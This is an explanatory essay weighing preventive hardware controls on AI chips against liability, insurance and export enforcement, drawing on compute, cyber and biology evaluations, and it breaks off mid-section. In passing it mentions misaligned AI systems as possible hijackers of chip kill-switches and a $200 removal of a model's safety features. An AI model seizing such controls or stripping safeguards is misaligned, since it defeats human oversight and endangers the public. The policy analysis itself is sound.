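# Do national-security risks from AI justify preventive controls built into chips?

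## The case for preventive chip controls and the case against

A chip-level control is a feature in a processor's hardware or built-in software that lets someone other than the user check or limit how the chip works. Much of the literature calls this a "hardware-enabled mechanism". Researchers and some members of the US Congress have proposed such controls for AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Supporters argue that some harms from AI, above all catastrophes and threats to national security, would be too large to leave to punishment afterwards. Critics answer that the power to reach into every advanced chip would itself be dangerous, and that protecting users' data does not remove the dangers.

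### AI chips and the firms that make them

Training an AI model means adjusting it through a very large number of calculations on a body of data. Running the finished model takes far less computing power, or compute, for any one user, but the total across all users usually exceeds what training took. The most capable models need thousands of AI chips working together as one machine.

A rule that covers only AI chips would affect a tiny share of all chips and leave phones and laptops alone. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips overall.

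Very few firms can make AI chips, because each of the main parts is hard to produce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three: the logic, which does the calculating; the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data; and the advanced packaging, which joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer would need more than money to compete. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, with five US companies holding over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

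Chips are an attractive place to apply rules because they are physical objects. Officials can count them, sellers can withhold them, and only one user can occupy a chip at a time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free.

### What the United States has restricted since 2022

Export controls are government limits on which goods companies may sell to which countries and buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. These controls also apply to foreign factories that use American technology, as nearly every maker of advanced chips does.

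In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of Nvidia's leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, and of some equipment for making advanced chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, BIS restricted those in 2023, and Nvidia then produced the H20, which performed below the new limits. In 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, followed in January 2025, but the next administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.

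Since then, the US has both loosened and tightened its controls. In August 2025 BIS approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, and the White House attached a 25% tariff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The newest rule made two main changes that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that rents out large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and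 Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that legally exported chips will be diverted to buyers or countries not allowed to have them.

### From the border to the chip

An export licence controls the shipment of chips. Once they have shipped, the exporting government knows little about where they go. Smugglers exploit this by buying chips through a shell company in a third country, relabelling them and sending them on. A control built into the chip is meant to keep working after the sale.

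Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check how far a chip is from a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which proves the chip's identity cryptographically. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time. If the chip is licensed for Malaysia and the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply that fast shows that the chip isn't in Shenzhen. The check reveals nothing about the user's data, and it can't switch the chip off.

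Other designs can disable a chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically for the chip to keep working. CNAS holds that this requires neither secret monitoring nor "back doors", but grants that today's security features need strengthening before anyone relies on them against a determined adversary who has physical access to the chip. Objections to controls that can disable a chip may not apply to controls that only check it, and vice versa.

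### The argument for acting before the harm

An ex ante measure is a rule or device that acts in advance to prevent harm, such as a requirement that oil tankers have double hulls. An ex post measure is a penalty, tax or damages claim that follows the harm, such as a fine for an oil spill. All the controls described so far are ex ante.

Sastry and colleagues note that policymakers have often preferred ex post regulation, which penalizes harm after it occurs, but they make an exception for harms too large for anyone to compensate. A company might be able to pay for a billion dollars of damage, but nobody could pay for an engineered pandemic, so the threat of liability is a poor substitute for prevention. "Catastrophic risks and risks to national security often have this nature," they write, and they conclude that policymakers could limit compute controls to risks that penalties after the fact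 would fail to address.

In context, this passage is closer to a limit on compute controls than a licence to build them into chips. It is the third of five guardrails in a chapter on the dangers of governing compute, and its summary version begins with the word "only". Sastry and colleagues have just called compute governance "often a blunt tool" that works far upstream of both the harms it targets and the benefits. They therefore advise policymakers not to use compute controls for ordinary harms. They say national-security risks "often" warrant such controls, which leaves room for exceptions. The guardrail also isn't specifically about features inside chips, since "compute controls" in the paper include reporting duties for cloud companies and limits on who may buy.

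Sastry and colleagues set a further condition for controls inside the chip. Remote enforcement, by which they mean a chip that stops or slows when its authorisation lapses, "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A disaster far beyond anyone's power to compensate would therefore pass the compensation test, but it might well fail this condition if it were so improbable that its expected harm was modest.

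One reason for that extra caution is that attackers could take control of a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. The paper counts misaligned AI systems (ones pursuing goals their makers did not intend) among the possible attackers. Sastry and colleagues also call this whole class of mechanisms "highly speculative", say their feasibility and robustness are unproven, and offer the examples as directions for research. The nineteen authors do not all endorse every claim in the paper, and they say they differ widely on which of its mechanisms would be desirable.

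In an earlier chapter, Sastry and colleagues argue for acting early. Most product regulation works at the point of use, but this is harder with AI for two reasons. First, someone can run a copy of a trained model on a fairly small amount of hardware, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states that steal a model are hard to monitor and care less about legal penalties. Second, some harms spread far beyond the place where the model runs. The design for a new pathogen, for example, can be sent anywhere. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate the development of the most powerful models as well as their use, and that compute is the most practical input to track.

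That is a fair argument for monitoring large training projects, but it is far from enough to justify building a switch into the chip, because a government could do much of the monitoring through reports from the companies that own the data centres.

### Vipra's reply

Three months later a critic, Jai Vipra, took up the exception for national security in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), an article for the Oxford journal *St Antony's International Review*. Vipra writes that Sastry and colleagues consider some risks, especially those to national security, possibly large enough to call for "ex-ante measures like hardware controls". This is slightly stronger than the guardrail, because it omits "only" and refers to controls inside chips rather than compute controls in general. But it has some support elsewhere in Sastry and colleagues' paper, which says that remote enforcement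 could be beneficial where AI poses catastrophic risks.

Vipra disputes what she calls the "primacy of national security" and objects to how governments use the term. She regards the fears in question as "short-term and vague", and holds that US policy on AI chips mixes security with the promotion of American industry. Later events have given the second charge some support, since it is hard to explain on security grounds alone why a government would take a percentage of the sales it had restricted as dangerous. But she does not argue that AI catastrophes are improbable, or that fines would be enough to prevent them, so she leaves unanswered the argument that some harms would be too large to compensate.

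The rest of her case concerns four drawbacks that, in her view, would remain even if engineers completely solved the problems of data security and privacy.

The first cost is government control. A government that can stop dangerous computing can also stop computing it finds inconvenient, including the ordinary business of a company whose rivals it favours. Vipra expects function creep, the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose, and compares facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Perfect privacy protection would presumably reduce the surveillance part of this cost, but the controller could still refuse to renew a user's licence, because encryption only limits what the controller can learn about the user.

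Vipra has a similar worry about commercial control. If a chip needs a renewable licence, its maker keeps some control over it after the sale. She points to digital locks on films and software, which tied customers to particular suppliers and helped to concentrate markets, and fears similar effects on new competitors and academic researchers in AI.

CNAS suggests that controls inside chips could help countries verify one another's promises about AI. Vipra replies that other governments could not rule out that the United States was also making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a secret back door. She draws on international relations scholars' finding that trust has to exist before an agreement and does not follow from one.

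The controls could also encourage delinking, the growth of separate technology supply chains. The more valuable AI is, the more reason China has to build its own chips when it cannot freely buy American ones. Vipra concedes that delinking is "not objectively undesirable", since parallel industries might offer more choice and be easier for national governments to regulate. But she argues that it defeats the purpose of the controls, because the target countries would escape them while governments and companies kept their new powers over everyone else.

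Sastry and colleagues share several of Vipra's concerns, including abuse of power, concentration of power and economic damage, and they too warn that denying chips to China could eventually produce a wholly separate supply chain. But they would keep chip-level enforcement in reserve for extreme cases, within legal safeguards. Vipra thinks the safeguards would not last and wants policymakers to refuse the mechanism from the start. Her arguments about licences and lock-in apply much more strongly to an operating licence than to a location check that cannot stop a chip from working, though both may arouse suspicion abroad.

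### The questions in order

Someone judging a particular proposal has six questions to answer in order, because a "no" to any of the first three is enough to reject the control without weighing its costs.

1. Is prevention needed, or would penalties and damages claims after the harm deter it well enough?
2. Does the danger run through AI chips? A control inside them cannot reach a model that people can build and run on ordinary hardware.
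3. Does the control reduce the danger, once the people it targets start trying to get round it?
4. What does the control cost, to the firms and users who obey it as well as to relations between states?
5. Would its limits hold after the emergency that justified them has passed, or under a government with other aims?
6. Does the balance favour the control over the best alternative, which may be ordinary export enforcement with more staff?

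## When prevention is better than penalties after the harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, prevents harm as well as compensating for it. A delivery company that must pay whenever one of its vans injures someone has a reason to hire careful drivers, and the government doesn't need to work out what careful driving is worth. Preventive controls in AI chips are therefore justified only if the risk is serious and liability would do too little to reduce it.

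### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out a classic comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked when society should rely on liability and when it should impose safety rules that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. He identified four factors:

1. Who knows more about the risk. A firm usually knows better than an official how its product could fail and what a remedy would cost. Liability lets the firm act on that knowledge, while a safety rule can only be as good as the official's information.
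2. Whether the injurer can pay. Nobody can lose more than they own, so a firm has little financial reason to worry about the part of a loss that exceeds its assets.
3. Whether the injurer can escape suit. Victims may never learn who harmed them, or the culprit may live beyond the reach of any court that would hear them.
4. Administrative cost. Courts have work to do only after an accident, but a regulator must check everyone all the time, including the many who would never have hurt anybody.

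The case for safety rules is stronger when those who cause harm could not pay for it or could not be traced. Firms' knowledge of the risks and the expense of running a regulator usually favor liability instead. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

In a formal model from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he found that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best. If liability would only partly deter an AI harm, that is therefore a reason to supplement liability rather than replace it with prevention.

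### A firm with too little to lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell returned to injurers who are "judgment proof," meaning too poor to pay what a court orders. He points out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs others $30,000. Such people take too little care, and they also take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost.

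In a hypothetical example, an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $1 trillion loss. A precaution costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that loss from 0.1% to 0.05%.

- Society's expected gain is 0.05% of $1 trillion, or $500 million a year.
- The firm's expected gain is 0.05% of $10 billion, or $5 million a year.

Society would gain five times what the precaution costs, but the firm would gain only a twentieth of that cost, so a firm that cares only about money won't take it.

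The firm would need to be worth $200 billion before the precaution justified its cost, because 0.05% of that is $100 million. That is a fifth of the possible loss, so a firm can be far too poor to compensate its victims and still have enough at stake to take care. The compensation test that Sastry and colleagues apply is therefore slightly off, because a firm's behaviour depends on whether the precaution saves the firm more than it costs.

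The figures above assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If courts regard the precaution as proper care, taking it removes all of the firm's expected liability instead of half, and the necessary wealth falls to $100 billion. The same holds generally in Shavell's 1986 model, where negligence gives poor injurers stronger incentives to take care than strict liability does. This advantage depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which is hard with a technology this new.

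Some AI developers are rich enough for these thresholds to matter. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. He finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay for a disaster of about $20 billion, which he takes as the most that commercial insurers could cover. They might be unable to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and a start-up might be unable to pay for even a $20 billion one.

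Trout thinks the rich firms have other reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits their competitors, and founders tend to be overconfident. Liability doesn't correct overconfidence, because a founder who is sure that a disaster won't happen doesn't expect to pay damages for one.

### Foreign states and criminal groups

An injurer's wealth hardly matters if no court can make it pay. Courts generally grant foreign states immunity from suit, with some exceptions, and a criminal gang in a country that won't extradite its members can ignore a judgment. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds anonymous attackers, autonomous AI systems and harms with no single culprit to the cases where ordinary enforcement fails. It argues that controls on computing power become more valuable there, because governments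 can act on a few concentrated suppliers even when they can't reach the end user. This is a better argument for chip controls than the one about the size of the harm, because it would hold even if the damage were a few million dollars.

An attacker that nobody can sue may still be deterred by the threat of other penalties after the harm. Governments impose sanctions on each other, expel diplomats and retaliate. These penalties work badly when nobody can identify the attacker, or when the attacking state is willing to accept them.

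Penalties can usually also reach someone in the supply chain. A foreign buyer gets restricted chips through exporters, resellers or cloud companies, many of which have assets in countries with working courts. Shavell suggests extending liability from the injurer to other parties who have money at stake and can control what the injurer does. For chips, that could mean heavy fines for an exporter who sells to a shell company without checking who owns it. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so better detection may achieve more than bigger fines. So a location check that can't stop a chip partly supports penalties after the offence, since it shows investigators which exporter's chips have gone missing.

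Irreversible harm is the other usual reason for prevention. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of election interference, because nobody can rerun the vote without the interference. Liability may also prevent irreversible harm, since people know beforehand that they could face a ruinous fine, but mistakes in setting the penalty are more dangerous when the harm can't be undone. If fines for oil spills turn out to be too low, a government can raise them after the first spill. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before a government learned that its penalties were too low. Speed has a similar effect, because an attack on a power grid may be over before any official can respond.

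### "Catastrophic" and "national security" are different categories

Sastry and colleagues mention catastrophic risks and national-security risks together, and it's easy to apply the argument for one to the other. *Mapping AI Policy* uses the word "security" broadly, listing mass-produced phishing emails and stolen chatbot histories as threats alongside biological and nuclear weapons. A company can compensate people for stolen chat histories. Phishing does real damage, but it has been around for decades, and societies cope with it through spam filters, police work and bank refunds.

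A catastrophe can also happen without an enemy. Suppose an AI company's model, working as an agent for an electricity firm, blacks out half a continent by mistake. The loss might be enormous, but a government can find the company and inspect it, license it or shut it down. The size of the harm is still a reason for prevention, although the argument that attackers are out of reach does not apply.

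Some security harms never take the form of a distinct event. If a rival army uses AI chips to design better missiles, there may be no accident, no victim and no claim for damages for many years. Penalties after the harm are useless in such cases, even though the harm may be neither vast nor irreversible. Much of the case for export controls concerns gradual advantages of this kind. Supporters who cite national security to justify a chip-level control should therefore also have to explain whose behaviour ordinary penalties would fail to change, and why.

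### Whether insurance can restore the incentive

Before giving up on liability, a government could require firms to insure against the harm they might cause. Shavell shows why this helps. Full cover for the hypothetical developer would cost about $1 billion a year, which is 0.1% of $1 trillion. Spending $100 million on the precaution would cut the premium to $500 million, so the firm would take it without being ordered to. The firm might also decide that the business isn't worth running with a billion-dollar premium, which is the right decision if the business earns less than that.

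The scheme works only if insurers can see what the firm does. If they can't, the premium is the same whether or not the firm is careful, and compulsory insurance leaves the firm with less reason to be careful than it would have without insurance, because its own $10 billion is no longer at risk.

A larger difficulty is that nobody sells such a policy. Trout puts the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at around $1.1 trillion, and this one loss would consume nearly all of it. With the $20 billion of cover that he thinks is feasible, taking the precaution would cut the developer's premium by only $10 million a year. Even with the $5 million that it saves on its own assets, the developer would still be $85 million short.

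Existing insurance policies also leave out much of what worries security officials. Trout says it is "all but guaranteed" that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harms, and failures of critical infrastructure. He proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer that they own jointly. Each would then have a reason to watch the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

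Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest catastrophe bonds, which would bring in capital from outside the insurance industry. Buyers of these bonds earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout has also proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk, which would in effect tax dangerous development. He accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction, but expects that precautions against lesser catastrophes would reduce the chance of the worst ones, to the extent that they share causes.

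Legal scholars disagree about how much liability and insurance can do. *Mapping AI Policy* cites Gabriel Weil, who considers liability the most suitable tool for regulating AI, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who stress the limits of liability and insurance and prefer more transparency requirements. On the evidence here, insurance looks useful for accidents with losses in the billions caused by companies that can be made to buy it, but it does almost nothing about a hostile government.

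### What regulators may not know

Even if liability and insurance both fall short, Shavell's first factor weighs against officials stepping in early, because they would have to guess what the harm will look like before any has happened.

Sastry and colleagues cite two law professors, Brian Galle and Noam Kolt, on the choice between preventing harm and penalising it afterwards. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that policymakers have a duty to anticipate rare, society-wide disasters, and doubts that market forces will deal with them. He cites COVID-19 as evidence of the damage that overlooking such events can do. Galle (2015), in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, disagrees with earlier scholars who mostly favoured waiting because governments know much more once a harm has occurred. He replies that waiting can have prohibitive social costs, especially when firms with limited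 liability cause the harm. His simulations suggest that when firms differ from one another, even modest advance information greatly reduces the cost of regulating early.

Galle's article gives less support to chip controls than its title might suggest. His standard example of an ex ante measure is a corrective tax, which a firm pays when it takes the risk instead of after the damage. (The taxes Sastry and colleagues have in mind come after the harm.) A firm can pay Galle's tax and still go ahead, but it has no such choice if the chip won't run. His examples also come from other fields: obesity, bank failures, state budgets and intellectual property.

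The law professor Kyle Logue answered him in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016), arguing that the best response to many market failures combines prevention with penalties after the harm. Logue also notes that liability insurance turns such penalties into a form of regulation beforehand.

Taxes may be a poor way to regulate AI in any case. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use an economic model to show that taxes fall short of the best outcome, because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and the regulator can't observe what each developer believes. In their two-stage solution, the regulator first decides whether a system may go straight to the public or must undergo a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. This achieves the best possible outcome in the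 model, and its advantage is that the regulator can learn from the trial before making a final decision.

Rules written early can also fail to cover the models they were meant for. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of rules that apply only to models above a fixed threshold. Developers later began to produce "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from an extra round of training at the end. Many of the thresholds would have excluded these models, although they were plainly among the most advanced. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, discuss the general difficulty that technology often changes faster than the law, known as the "pacing problem".

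A mistake in hardware would be harder to correct than a mistake in a regulation. A government can amend a threshold in months, but nobody can change the circuits of chips already in data centres, and their owners may use them for years. Designers can avoid this problem by letting officials change the terms of a chip's licence remotely, but that also gives officials the open-ended power that Vipra objects to.

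### Preventive measures outside the chip

Even if a risk needs prevention, the preventive measure doesn't have to be in the chip. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules that apply before a system is trained, between training and release, and once it is in use. A control in the chip acts at the first of these stages or even earlier, when there may be no model to examine, so it is blunt. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of virology, where the same knowledge could help someone design a weapon or a vaccine, and only someone who can see how people use the model is likely to know which.

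Licensing is the most direct alternative. A government could require companies to get permission, based on tests, before they train or release the most powerful models, much as in the two-stage scheme of Guerreiro and colleagues. This lets officials judge the actual model, but it requires an agency with enough expertise to do so, and testing before release would not stop a spy from stealing the model during the tests.

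Lighter rules for developers already exist. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. These laws cost little compared with redesigning a chip, but they rely heavily on what companies choose to tell the state.

Audits could check what the companies say. Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This gives up some of the deterrent effect of lawsuits in exchange for more care before any harm occurs, so its value depends on how strict the auditors are. There is a real risk that auditors would lower their standards to compete for clients, though Ball includes safeguards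 against this.

Any of these could push the invented developer to take its $100 million precaution. A licence could require it, an auditor could make it a condition of the certificate, and an insurer could charge more without it. A chip would be less useful, because it can report where it is or whether someone has renewed its authorisation, but it can't detect whether the firm tested its model properly or trained its staff. At most, an operating licence could let a regulator threaten to stop the firm's chips, but a regulator could do much the same to a company in its own country with an ordinary court order.

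Foreign states and criminal groups are different, because they will not apply for a licence or cooperate with an auditor. One option is to make their attacks less damaging. *Mapping AI Policy* recommends such defences wherever they are possible, including faster vaccine development and AI systems that find and repair security flaws. The other option is to keep them from getting the means of attack. Ordinary export licences are already meant to do this before any harm occurs, without changing the chip's design. The case for building controls into chips therefore depends on the chips that are obtained despite licensing, and on how much harm their new owners could do with them.

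## Which dangers depend on access to advanced chips

A diverted AI chip is dangerous only if its new owner can do something with it that they couldn't do with an ordinary computer or a rented one. Four dangers come up most often in the debate: a rival state's use of AI for war and spying, AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help with biological or chemical weapons, and the training of dangerous systems without outside oversight. They depend on advanced chips to very different degrees, mainly because training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running an existing one.

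### Training a model and running it

Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume it reaches 30% of that in practice. At that rate, training takes about 19 million chip-hours, so a company with 10,000 H100s would need eleven weeks, while someone who bought 50 smuggled ones would need more than 40 years.

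Running one copy of a trained model takes only enough hardware to hold it in memory. That can be a laptop for a small model, or one or more servers full of AI chips for the largest. Running thousands of copies at once, for customers or an army, takes many chips.

Changing a model can be cheap too. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one chip and $200 to strip the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model that anyone could download.

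The compute needed for any given ability also falls every year, because developers find more efficient algorithms and each dollar buys more operations, while the best models keep using more compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may therefore influence when an ability becomes available, and to whom, but not whether it ever does. A control that delays an ability by two years is much less useful if nobody builds defences in that time.

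### A rival state's armed forces and spies

The best public evidence that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants American AI chips comes from its own purchasing records. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name specific chips, including the restricted Nvidia A100 (in 177 records) and H100 (in 58). A cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. In the largest contract, worth about $55 million, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 computers from a Chinese distributor.

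McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a Chinese military (PLA) laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to support electromagnetic and infrared modelling with AI models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Other units wanted DeepSeek models for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, practising cyberattacks and propaganda. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of similar PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 that concerned command, intelligence and targeting.

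A request for a chip doesn't show that the chip arrived or improved a weapon. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of the notices they read require domestic technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but some units keep trying to buy them.

Many of the known purchases involve far fewer chips than a training run needs. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months while obscuring their military and intelligence ties. Such small purchases make sense if the Chinese military gets its models from civilian companies, as McFaul and Bresnick argue it does. In their account, companies such as DeepSeek train the models, often on American chips, and PLA units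 then use them.

A chip control might weaken the PLA in two ways, one far harder than the other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, so keeping sixteen chips away from one laboratory there is close to hopeless. It is more realistic to keep tens of thousands away from the companies that train the models, which would also make it harder to run AI throughout the armed forces.

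A military can also rent computing time instead of buying chips. WireScreen describes a $2.8 million agreement under which a PLA logistics force can buy computing time from Paratera, a Chinese company. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, and the military sends its work over the network. A location check might expose chips that reached the data centre illegally, but it would not flag military use of chips that were there legally.

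### How far Chinese models trail, and how much of that is compute

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months, depending largely on who chose the tests. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead. It cited a ranking for front-end coding, a narrow skill. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about two months behind, according to the company's own results.

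The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) instead found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. It chose nine tests in five fields before it saw any results, and developers could not easily have trained on two of them. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, the model scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Its developer placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

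Epoch AI calculates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Dan Wang, writing in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months. Seven or eight months is probably a fair estimate, since developers prefer to publish the tests on which they do well.

The American lead in compute is much larger. CSIS puts it at about three to one in the number of accelerators, and higher after accounting for the better quality of American chips. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. If compute alone determined progress in AI, a lead of that size ought to put the United States more than eight months ahead.

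Part of the explanation is that research speed doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If the same relation held at lower levels of compute, halving a Chinese lab's compute would slow its research by about 30%.

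Chinese labs also work around the shortage. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that necessity has made efficiency much more central to their research than to that of American labs. They also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. CNAS (2026) points out that the better model produces those answers on American hardware, so the Chinese developer can save its own chips for other work. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think this alone explains their progress. No control inside a Chinese lab's chips would prevent distillation. The companies that own the American models would have to find and close the accounts used for it.

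Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that a policy built on hardware no longer suits the technology. Its main example is DeepSeek's cheap and highly competitive models, and it predicts that small models will matter more as companies put AI to practical use. But DeepSeek's success doesn't show that chips have stopped mattering, because an American lab can use the same efficiency gains on several times as much hardware. Chinese companies are also still short of chips. According to the Asia Society, Zhipu, which develops GLM, had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier level after demand overwhelmed its servers.

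On this evidence, a shortage of chips sets China's best models back by some months and has a larger effect on how many copies it can run. The number of copies may matter more in a long conflict. Parrack argues that even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many "AI workers" as China, enough to assign several defenders to each Chinese attacker.

The number of months Chinese models are behind American ones could also change if American companies slowed down for safety. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. It focuses particularly on distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks comparatively easy to fix.

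### Cyberattacks

In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies measured how well Kimi K3 could break into computer systems. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

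A second test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The leading models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That is already a serious capability for criminals to have. Axios reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in April that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away.

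Training such a model takes a great many chips, but using it to attack a company doesn't take many. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by 27 July, and the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks in the tests. Each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An attempt would cost at most about $350 at the price DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro's output, which was $3.48 per million tokens. Even if Kimi K3 cost several times more, an attempt would still be cheap for an extortion gang.

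Downloadable models also catch up with the best closed ones quickly. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cyber skills, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a UK AISI finding that recent downloadable models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Many people who run these models don't need smuggled hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread, and chips in a licensed data centre would pass every location check.

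Chip controls could still help indirectly by slowing Chinese training. The strongest downloadable models for cyberattacks in mid-2026 were Chinese, so slower training there would also delay the tools that criminals download. A few extra months would help if defenders used them to repair software. An operating licence on exported chips would do little to stop a gang that rents a server for a weekend under a false name, but identity checks by the cloud company might stop it.

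### Biological and chemical weapons

AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, regard help with biological weapons as one of the most important emerging risks from their models. The largest public experiment on this risk had fairly reassuring results about the danger from beginners, but it tested models from mid-2025.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters.

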